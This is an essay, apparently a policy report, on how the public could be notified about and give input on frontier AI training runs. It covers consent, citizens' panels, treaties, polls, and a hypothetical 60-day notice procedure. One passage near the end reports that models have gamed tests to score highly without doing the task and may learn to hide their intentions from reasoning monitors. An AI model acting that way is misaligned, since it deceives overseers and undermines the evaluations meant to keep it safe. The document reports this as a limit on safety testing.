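An elected government is the obvious substitute, since its citizens have authorised it to decide for them and can vote it out, and it can weigh benefits against risks. But an election covers many subjects at once, so a government can win even if most voters disagree with it about AI. In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). President Trump has opposed slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Voters who disagree with him have no obvious alternative, since 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well.

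This does not make the government's decisions illegitimate, because representatives may reasonably disagree with their voters. The more serious gap is that about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States and have no vote there.

A citizens' panel could include some of the people a training run affects. If organisers chose 1,000 people by lot from the world's population, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. Its members could weigh the risks without having to win an election. However, nobody would have authorised them to consent on other people's behalf, and no world government exists to carry out their recommendations. A panel is therefore more useful for advising an authority that can act than for giving consent.

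Van de Poel proposes replacing the demand for consent with 16 conditions adapted from the ethics of medical experiments. The table applies the main ones to a frontier model in the United States.

| Condition | How far current practice meets it |
|---|---|
| Try other reasonable ways to learn about the risks first | Partly. Companies experiment with smaller models, but larger ones can still surprise them |
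| Be able and willing to change or stop the experiment | Possible while the company has the only copy, but not after it publishes the model |
| Scale up gradually | Partly. Companies often test a model with a small group, but a release can reach millions of people within days |
| Inform the people exposed | Rarely before training |
| Get approval from a democratically legitimate body | No. Training needs no approval |
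| Let people influence the experiment and withdraw from it | Users can stop using a model, but the victim of a cyberattack cannot withdraw |
| Protect vulnerable people and share risks and benefits fairly | Mostly up to the company and to general laws |
| Make harm reversible, or compensate for it | Victims may be able to sue afterwards |

These conditions are more practical than unanimous consent, because a company or a legislature could meet most of them. Approval by a legitimate body replaces individual consent, and the conditions on influence, withdrawal and fairness protect minorities from the majority. But van de Poel says the conditions are not a checklist and that strong moral reasons can override any of them. A regulator therefore cannot use the framework to decide how many unmet conditions should stop a project.

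His framework also concerns the introduction of technology into society. A developer could reply that training a model and testing it in isolation is the kind of preliminary study the first condition calls for. That argument is good while the model stays isolated, but it fails once employees use the model for ordinary work or the tests put outsiders at risk.

A single vote before training does not let people withdraw their consent later. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) argue that democratic consent is continuous and that people must be able to revoke it. In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories. OpenAI reversed the change about a week later. The complaints clearly influenced the company, but Dai and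 colleagues point out that this problem was easy to share on social media. They propose a permanent system that collects reports and looks for patterns, as health authorities do for the side effects of vaccines. Such a system would help only with harms that leave time for a correction.

### The case against democratising AI

Some philosophers doubt that the public should take a direct part in such decisions at all. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

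- Much of AI does not exercise the kind of power that needs democratic approval.
- Existing governments and regulators already cover much of the ground.
- Participation takes time and money, which poorer people can least afford to give.
- Participants may concentrate on the technology and overlook other moral problems.
- More participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to demand it.

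Himmelreich would instead make the public bodies that already govern AI more democratic. The third objection fits the evidence from housing meetings, where older people and homeowners dominated. The second objection is weaker for training, because existing bodies give the public almost no say over a planned run. Himmelreich could answer that this is a reason to improve those bodies. A licensing authority that had to consult the public might satisfy both sides.

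In *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective*, Noorman and Swierstra (2023) object that AI also influences democratic processes. If people get their political information from a few companies' models, the elections that are supposed to control those companies may work less well. This is a reason to decide early, though it doesn't show that direct participation would work better than ordinary politics.

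Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that people deserve a hearing even if it doesn't improve the result, because ignoring them treats them as inferiors. They cite an experiment in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods among their members. People did not think the algorithm was fairer when it was explained to them, but they did when they could discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman acknowledge that people may simply have discovered that the result was already good.

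Wielinga and Buijsman's argument supports giving people the power to be informed, to be heard and to get a reasoned answer. It gives less support to a power to refuse, since a decision-maker can treat people as equals and still decide against them. They also require decision-makers to be genuinely willing to consider what people need, so a hearing held only to win goodwill would not be enough.

Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, identify eight sceptical arguments that they consider mistaken, while accepting that democratisation may have real drawbacks. Part of the dispute is over what "democratising" means. Companies sometimes say they are democratising AI when they give more people access to it, for example through free accounts, which give users no say over the next model. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What’s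 Democratic About ‘Democratizing AI’?*, point out that access is not collective governance.

### Publics on the other side of a border

Environmental law already gives some rights to people who cannot vote where a project is decided. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, has more than 40 parties, mostly in Europe. If a planned project is likely to cause significant harm in another country, the host government must notify that country no later than it informs its own public. People in the affected area get the same opportunity to comment as people in the host country. The two governments then consult, and the host government must take the results into account, though it still makes the decision alone.

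Britain approved the Hinkley Point C nuclear power station in 2013 without notifying its neighbours, because it considered serious harm abroad unlikely. After complaints from Germany and Ireland, the Espoo Convention's compliance committee found in 2016 that Britain should have notified them, because a severe accident with effects abroad could not be ruled out. Construction still went ahead. The case suggests that even a small chance of a very serious accident can create a duty to notify, which would be a useful precedent for AI.

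The convention would be hard to apply to a training run. It covers effects on the environment and on human health and safety, and economic effects only where they follow from environmental ones. A translator abroad who lost her job to a model would therefore have no claim. The convention also excludes effects that are "exclusively of a global nature", so although it gives neighbouring countries rights, it offers little help against a danger the whole world shares.

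The High Seas Treaty, in force since 17 January 2026, covers international waters, which belong to no country. If a planned activity there may have more than a minor or temporary effect, or if its effects are poorly understood, the country in charge of the activity must examine whether it needs a full environmental assessment. If it does, that country publishes its plans and invites comments from every state and the public. It must consider and respond to the substantive comments. If the country decides that no assessment is necessary, other parties can register concerns, and a scientific body can make recommendations.

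The High Seas Treaty is a better model for AI than the Espoo Convention because it does not require outsiders to prove that they live near the project. Its assessment process can also start because an activity's effects are poorly understood, as those of a more capable AI model often are. But the country in charge still decides whether to authorise the activity, and the treaty is too new to show whether foreign comments affect those decisions. Most frontier developers are American, and the United States has ratified neither treaty. Even so, a similar agreement on AI could give the public in other countries notice and a chance to comment, while leaving the final decision with the government in charge.

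### Polls and public buy-in

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, published a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. It calls for a ban on developing such AI until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The requirement for public buy-in goes further than most safety proposals, because it would keep the ban in place even if experts agreed that development was safe. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures.

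The statement does not specify which public's buy-in is needed, how large a majority must agree or who would measure it. Its organisers published a poll alongside it, and one of them, Anthony Aguirre, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he said (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

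The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 U.S. adults in which 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, at least for now. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, while the other 34% would allow it once it was shown to be safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted development as fast as possible. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from this that 95% of Americans don't want a race, but some of those people may have had no firm opinion.

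Other American polls find widespread concern. Only 8% of the adults in Labow's poll thought AI was developing too slowly, and majorities of both Democrats and Republicans thought it was moving too fast. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that recruited people at random and finds more negative than positive views in each. In one, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI and 9% were more excited than concerned. In a separate poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

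People elsewhere are more hopeful. Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to be more fearful (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Feelings about AI are different from views on its pace, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that a poll of Americans cannot represent the views of people worldwide.

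Even a perfect global poll would not amount to consent, because consent is permission for a particular act, and these polls did not name a model, a developer or a set of safeguards. Respondents usually answer without studying the evidence, and their views can change once they study it, as may have happened on South Australia's nuclear waste jury. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. Roser notes that 37% of people in one survey chose a middle answer when they had the option.

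Respondents also know that their answers will not automatically lead to a decision. They have not agreed to accept the result, and the people who were not interviewed have not authorised them to decide on their behalf. This is also true of favourable polls, so a developer could not treat the hopeful answers in Gallup's 34 countries as permission to train a model.

Polls are good evidence that many people want somebody to control the pace of AI, though they may not want to do it themselves. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the course of advanced AI, respondents most often chose international scientific organisations, followed closely by national government agencies.

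## A notice-and-input procedure for a training run, worked through

A government that wanted to give people a say over AI training would have to decide which companies must announce their plans, how early, and what the public could do in response. The procedure here illustrates how those choices could fit together. No legislature has adopted it, and its time limits, prices and sample documents are hypothetical.

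The closest published proposal is Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. At first, companies would tell the government about planned frontier runs. Later, they would submit a risk assessment before each run, perhaps a "safety case" like those for nuclear power plants, which argues step by step that the run is acceptably safe. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments, and then decide whether the company may release the model. The plan mainly concerns companies, auditors and governments. The illustration follows a similar sequence but adds a role for the public.

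### The run and the trigger

Suppose a company plans to use 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can perform up to 2 × 10^15 operations a second, but achieves only about 35% of that in practice. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the total is

100,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP

This is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The run passes 10^25 FLOP in under two days and 10^26 in about 17. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the chips cost $6 million a day, or $540 million for the whole run.

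The trigger should depend on the total compute planned for the run. If the company had to give notice only after reaching 10^26 FLOP, it would already have spent about $100 million. The total should also include later training of the same model, as it would under the FRONTIER Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill counts any "substantial modification" together with the original run.

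Some proposals add a spending test. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, would cover only developers that have begun a run of at least 10^26 FLOP and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. At the prices in the example, 10^26 FLOP costs almost exactly $100 million, so the two tests would cover much the same companies. As computing became cheaper, the spending test would exempt smaller developers that met the compute test.

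Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that a compute threshold can work for long. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved version, and it is unclear whether to count the repeated work. It is also unclear whether to count the compute a company uses when one model writes training data for another. A threshold can also miss capable models. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, outperformed many larger ones in mathematics and programming but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP.

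Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A legislature could combine the two approaches. Spending would determine which companies must file plans, and planned computation would determine which runs need a separate notice.

### The public document

The company would publish a plan short enough for ordinary readers and give the regulator a confidential annex. The plan would cover most of the items on Belfield's list, such as dates, data and expected abilities. It would also include the alternatives the company considered and the results that would make it stop, both of which proved useful in environmental reviews and nuclear waste siting. The table shows what a fictional company might file for the example run.

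| Subject | Public plan | Confidential annex |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | Start between April and June, for about three months | Exact dates |
| Computation | Between 3 × 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP, with the number and type of chips |
| Data | Public web pages, licensed books and code, with no detailed data on dangerous viruses | A list of datasets and contracts |
| Expected abilities | Better than the company's best model at programming and laboratory planning | Forecast test scores, with ranges |
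| Alternatives | A run half the size, a start six months later, or no run | The cost of each |
| Reasons to stop | A test version can carry out a serious cyberattack without help | The exact tests, so that the company's own researchers cannot train the model to pass them |
| Outside testing | The testers' names and a promise of six weeks' access | Contracts and security arrangements |

The annex on stopping tests would go only to the regulator and the outside testers, since the company could otherwise prepare the model for the tests. The regulator would also need to compare the company's public and confidential forecasts. A company might publish a reassuring forecast while its confidential one predicted dangerous abilities, and a reader of the public plan could not detect this.

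### Timing and the cost of waiting

In the illustration, the company publishes its plan 60 days before the run. People have 30 days to comment, as under the EU's environmental rules. The company and the regulator then have 20 days to answer, which leaves 10 days for a challenge in court.

If the chips sit idle for all 60 days, the wait costs $360 million, or two-thirds as much as the run itself. A wait as long as the median US environmental impact statement took in 2024 would cost about $4.8 billion. But the chips don't have to be idle. If the notice period begins before the cluster is ready, the company loses money only on the days that remain:

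idle cost = chips × price per chip-hour × 24 × (waiting days − days until the cluster is ready)

The company pays nothing for idle chips if it publishes its plan at least 60 days before the cluster is ready, because the waiting period will be over by then. If it publishes 45 days before, the chips sit idle for 15 days, which costs $90 million. Data centres take so long to permit and build that the company usually has plenty of time to publish early enough.

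The company can use this method only for the first run on a new cluster. For later runs, it could give notice while still using the chips to train an earlier model or answer users' questions. If that work recovered 80% of the chips' cost, a 60-day wait would cost $72 million. The new model would still be somewhat delayed, unless the company had planned the run that far ahead anyway.

Giving notice earlier costs less, but the notice is less accurate. A company that announces a run a year in advance may not have chosen its data or training method, so people would be commenting on a plan that could change. The company would have to update the notice if, for example, the expected computation doubled or it added a risky kind of data. After a major change, the company would reopen comments on that subject only, without repeating the whole procedure.

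### Who gives input and who answers

The simplest rule is to let anyone comment, including people in other countries. This takes little effort and makes the regulator less likely to overlook a group. But organised interests would probably send most of the comments, as they do for other federal decisions. The regulator could also require comments from public bodies responsible for health, employment and cybersecurity. Their comments would probably carry more weight than a mass letter campaign.

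A citizens' panel would include people who would never write to a regulator. Sixty days is too short to recruit a new panel for each run, so this example uses a standing panel of 100 people chosen by lot each year. Its members would study how training works before the first plan arrives. The regulator would pay for their time and for independent advisers, and the panel could question the company in public.

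The company could be required to answer comments, since it knows what it can change, or the regulator could, since it has less reason to defend the plan. In this example, the company would say what it had changed and why it had rejected other suggestions, and the regulator would publish its view of those reasons. They would answer each argument once, however many people made it.

The published plan would also make it easier to trace how outside input influenced the run. If a company first announced that it would train on biological data and then removed the data after a health agency objected, outsiders could compare the two versions. A company might add risky features to its first plan just to remove them later, which is one reason for the regulator to see earlier internal drafts.

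AI could help officials read the comments, though it also makes it easy to send thousands of different ones. The US national laboratory PNNL (2025) reports that participants in a workshop on environmental permitting saw comment analysis as a promising use of AI. Northern Alaska Environmental Center's *AI is entering federal permitting* describes PermitAI, a platform with tools to process public comments on projects such as mines and data centres. Officials would have to check the results, because an automatic summary could easily omit the objection that a training run should not happen at all.

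### Conditions and refusal

The regulator could be allowed only to publish comments, or it could have the power to impose conditions on the run or refuse it. Conditions are the most flexible option. The regulator might order the company to leave out certain data, improve its security, or let outside experts test the unfinished model on days 30 and 60. It could also forbid employees from using the model for ordinary work until those experts finish.

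A condition needs a clear consequence. ARI's blueprint would require companies to state in their safety frameworks when they would stop development. If the regulator and the company disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development should stop until they resolved the dispute. In an emergency, senior officials could halt development at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Stopping the example run for 72 hours would cost $18 million in idle chips, a serious but bearable loss.

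The hardest part of giving a regulator the power to refuse a training run is setting the standard of proof. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that the FRONTIER Act calls catastrophic. Under that standard, a regulator could hardly ever refuse a training run before it began.

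Belfield would not let a company begin a training run until it convinced the regulator that the risks were low enough. This lets the regulator refuse a run, but it also lets a cautious official stop almost any run, because nobody can prove that an untrained model will be safe. A narrower rule would allow refusal only if the company has no adequate plan for detecting and containing dangerous abilities. The company can show that it has such a plan without knowing exactly what the model will be able to do.

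In the United States, the government would need a law authorizing any of these powers. Just Security, a legal publication, argues that courts would quickly stop a mandatory permit scheme that lacked a plausible basis in statute. Companies could also challenge the law itself. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines how they might use the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment to challenge limits on developing or releasing models. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if lawmakers prepare for these challenges.

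### Court review

A court could review only whether the company and the regulator followed the procedure, or also whether the decision was reasonable. Reviewing only the procedure suits a short timetable, because a judge can tell fairly quickly whether a plan omits alternatives or the regulator ignored a serious objection, but would need much longer to judge a forecast of a model's abilities.

The time limit for lawsuits also has to suit the length of the run. The 150 days allowed by the new US permitting law would let someone sue two months after the example run finished. Ten days would be enough for a group that had followed the process, but not for anyone who found out about it late. The regulator could partly solve this by sending every notice to everyone who had signed up to receive them.

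If the judge found a flaw, stopping the run would cost $6 million a day, while letting everything continue would leave the challengers with almost no leverage. The judge could instead let training continue but forbid the company to use or release the model until it corrected the flaw, which would give it a strong reason to do so quickly. But this would not help people who objected to the training itself, such as authors whose books were in the data, so the judge would need the power to stop the run in those cases.

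### Notice for each run or for a whole year

Belfield writes that only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, each only once or twice a year. With five to ten such companies, a regulator would receive five to 20 notices a year. That estimate dates from 2024, and companies now train models in more stages and release them more often. The alternative to a notice for each run is a yearly notice for everything a company plans to train.

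| | Notice for each run | Yearly notice for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| What people can assess | One model, with its data and forecast | The pace and direction of all the company's training, including experiments |
| Idle chips for two runs like the example | Up to $720 million | None, if both runs fit the plan |
| Time for a citizens' panel | A few weeks | Several months |
| Easiest way to evade it | Present a new run as more training of an old model | Write a plan vague enough to cover anything |

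Anthropic has asked for something similar for data centres, a "programmatic" environmental review that would cover many projects together. ARI's blueprint would also require reports that aren't tied to a single model. Companies would report quarterly on how far AI has automated their own research, and again within four business days of any major change. These reports would be confidential, but the government would publish a yearly summary.

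Yearly notice works better for the main decisions, because a company chooses its budget and research methods long before it prepares a particular run. The panel could ask whether the company should try to build much more capable models, and it would have months to hear evidence. But a yearly plan is too general for questions about a particular dataset or test, and would soon be out of date.

Combining a yearly plan with the 60-day procedure would probably work best. Each company would publish a yearly plan with limits, such as 6 × 10^26 FLOP for its largest run and 2 × 10^27 for all its training. A run within those limits would normally need only a short public announcement. A run that exceeded them, used a new kind of risky data or seemed likely to produce a dangerously capable model would have to go through the 60-day procedure. Companies would have a reason to plan carefully, because a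 vague plan with very high limits would attract more objections.

### Four variants and five objections

A legislature could adopt only part of the procedure. Notice alone would entitle people to be told about a run. Comments with a reasoned reply would also entitle them to be heard and answered. A panel that could set conditions would have bargaining power. A veto would let an elected government cancel a run during the notice period, after hearing from the panel. The table gives a rough judgement of how strong each objection is against each variant.

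| Objection | Notice only | Comment and reasoned answer | Panel with conditions | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Weak | Weak if notice is early | Moderate | Strong |
| Trade secrets and security | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Training abroad and gains for rivals | Weak | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
| Capture by organised interests | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong |
| Poor forecasts | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |

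#### Delay

Waiting does harm beyond leaving chips idle. If a model would help doctors or scientists, everyone who would benefit from it has to wait. A company that expects a long review may also put off safety improvements that require a new run.

Early notice answers most of this objection to the two milder variants, because the company can keep preparing. Conditions are more likely to cause delay, since the company may have to change its data or arrange more tests at the last moment. Holding the main discussion once a year would help. A veto causes the most serious delay, because a company may not want to buy chips until it knows it can use them. It would therefore need an answer before building the cluster, when the forecast is least reliable.

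#### Trade secrets and security

A published plan could help competitors and attackers. Putting some details in an annex, separate from the public plan, reduces this danger, and giving only a range for the amount of computation hides much of what a rival would want to know. Belfield points out that telling the public or a government should not raise the competition-law problems that could arise if companies exchanged the same information privately.

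A US environmental case involved stricter secrecy. In the 1970s the Navy built 48 earth-covered weapons stores at West Loch, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The stores could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy's own rules barred it from confirming or denying that they did. A local peace group and others sued for an environmental impact statement covering the risk of a nuclear accident near three airfields. An appeals court told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement on the effects of storing nuclear weapons there, without confirming that any were present.

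In *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed this decision. Congress had made publication of impact statements subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which exempts properly classified material, and the Court would not invent a new kind of document to get around that exemption. The Court also held that the Navy did not need a statement merely because the buildings could hold nuclear weapons. The Navy would need one if it proposed to store the weapons there, but it could keep that statement secret.

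Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result, but in his opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, he stressed that a secret project still needs an impact statement, because officials have to think about the effects even if the public cannot read the statement. He also wrote that agencies must release any unclassified material they can separate from the rest. Defense Department rules already called for putting classified material in annexes where feasible, so that the public could read the remainder.

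This supports the split between a public plan and an annex, but the case also shows the split's main weakness. Outsiders could not enforce the Navy's duty, because the Court decided that a trial over whether the Navy had complied would have revealed whether it had proposed to store the weapons. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Laine v. Weinberger* (1982) records that in June 1982 a federal court in California applied the same reasoning to another naval weapons store.

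A law on AI training should therefore require companies to publish at least the existence of each large run. An independent official should be able to read every annex and report publicly if one is missing or misleading. Current US policy has a problem like the Navy's. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that a classified benchmark determines which models the voluntary review covers under the June 2026 order. So outsiders cannot tell whether a company has left out a model that should have been reviewed.

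Secrecy is a stronger objection to a panel with real power, because its members would need to see some of the annex to set sensible conditions. They could sign confidentiality agreements, just as jurors in some trials must keep evidence secret, but 100 people are more likely to leak than ten officials. A smaller group from the panel could read the annex and tell the others whether it supported the company's public claims.

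#### Training abroad and gains for rivals

A company might move a run to a country without such rules, or a foreign competitor might overtake it while it waited. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk intelligence firm RANE, warns that recent US limits on releasing and exporting frontier models could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. If a company were six months ahead of its nearest rival, a full 60-day delay would shrink that lead by about a third.

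But RANE is concerned about selling and releasing models, which notice alone does not prevent. Other factors, such as power supply, probably matter more to the race than notice during construction. Anthropic reports that China added more than 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in a year, compared with several dozen in the United States. Belfield suggests making relocation harder by letting companies build up large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight. Governments could also apply the rules to any company that sells its models in their market, wherever it trains them.

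The objection is much stronger against a veto, because cancelling one company's run would do little if another company trained a similar model soon afterwards. Belfield proposes an international agency and an agreement to deny advanced chips to countries without certified rules, but expects these could take years or decades to build. A national veto would make more sense as a response to a risk that one company created by itself, such as poor security, than as a way to slow AI down in general.

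#### Capture by organised interests

Companies have the money and expertise to dominate a technical procedure. They could submit the longest comments, hire former regulators and persuade officials that important details are trade secrets. Large companies could also use the rules against smaller ones. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left out open-source developers when it previewed its rules for reviewing frontier models.

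Governments can capture the procedure too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at CAISSI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be independent. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president with secret control over releases could give one political party early access to a powerful model and deny it to the other. The think tank opposes the administration, but the danger would exist under any president.

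Notice alone is fairly hard to capture because nobody has to approve anything. An open comment period is more vulnerable, though published comments show who asked for a change. A panel chosen by lot is harder to lobby in advance, and replacing its members every year prevents companies from building close relationships with them. But whoever selects the evidence can still influence the panel, so an independent body should select it. Anyone trying to capture the process would gain the most from controlling a veto. If a legislature wanted one, it should at least require published reasons and allow a company to appeal.

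#### Forecasting a model's abilities

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a model's abilities are hardest to determine during training, and may sometimes be impossible to determine even afterwards. They also warn that if the law applies only to models with dangerous abilities, companies have a reason not to look for those abilities. A procedure that treats worrying forecasts more strictly would similarly encourage companies to make optimistic ones.

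Even a wrong forecast is useful for public notice, because people can compare it with the finished model. The company should face a penalty if its public forecast contradicts its internal one, but not if the model simply turns out differently than forecast. An honest company would then risk no penalty by publishing an uncertain forecast. The tests on days 30 and 60 would also give the regulator better information before the run ends.

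Refusing a run on the basis of a forecast is much harder to justify. Suppose that out of 1,000 planned runs, 50 would produce an unacceptably dangerous model. Forecasts identify 80% of those, but also wrongly flag 20% of the other 950. The share of flagged runs that are really dangerous is

40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

If the government cancelled every flagged run, about five out of six cancellations would be mistakes. Suppose tests of finished models identify 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flag 4% of the rest. Then 45 of 83 flagged models, or 54%, would be dangerous. All these rates are invented, but the comparison shows why a government might use forecasts to impose conditions and reserve refusal for finished models. If the possible harm were catastrophic, it might accept even five mistaken cancellations out of six.

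### What review before release does better

A review before release can examine the model itself instead of a forecast. Outside experts can try to make it plan a cyberattack, and the company can show whether its safeguards prevent this. Belfield would let regulators respond by requiring more tests, better safeguards or further post-training. The public could also comment on more concrete evidence, such as the model's answers to questions about medicine or elections.

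Such a review can be quick. The June order asks companies to submit their most powerful models up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. Later that month, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The Center for American Progress reports that the administration approved a wider launch by 8 July, 12 days after the first release. A gradual release lets a company correct problems while few people are using the model. A regulator could use the same period to collect public comments.

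This kind of power can also be arbitrary. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning, under criteria the public has never seen. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, the administration finished its review rules in August but had not published them by mid-October. Neither the public nor smaller developers could prepare for a review under unpublished rules.

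Tests of finished models have limits too, because a model could pass a test that it should have failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites research by OpenAI in which models found ways to get high scores without doing the task properly. A model may also learn to hide its intentions if developers monitor its written reasoning during training.

Review before release also comes too late for some decisions. By then, the company in the example has spent $540 million on chips and wants to earn it back, the pressure the court warned about in the 1973 breeder ruling. Employees may have used the model for weeks, and someone may have stolen it. Authors can no longer keep their work out of the training data, and if the panel suggests a smaller model, it is asking the company to throw away the one it has.

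OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed tests before release, and the Institute for Security and Technology compares Anthropic's plan to the way the Federal Aviation Administration checks aircraft. Under such a regime, the regulator could start from the earlier notice. It would compare the finished model with the published forecast and check whether the testers had received their promised six weeks. If the model was much more capable than the company had expected, the regulator could delay its release and ask the panel to consider it again.
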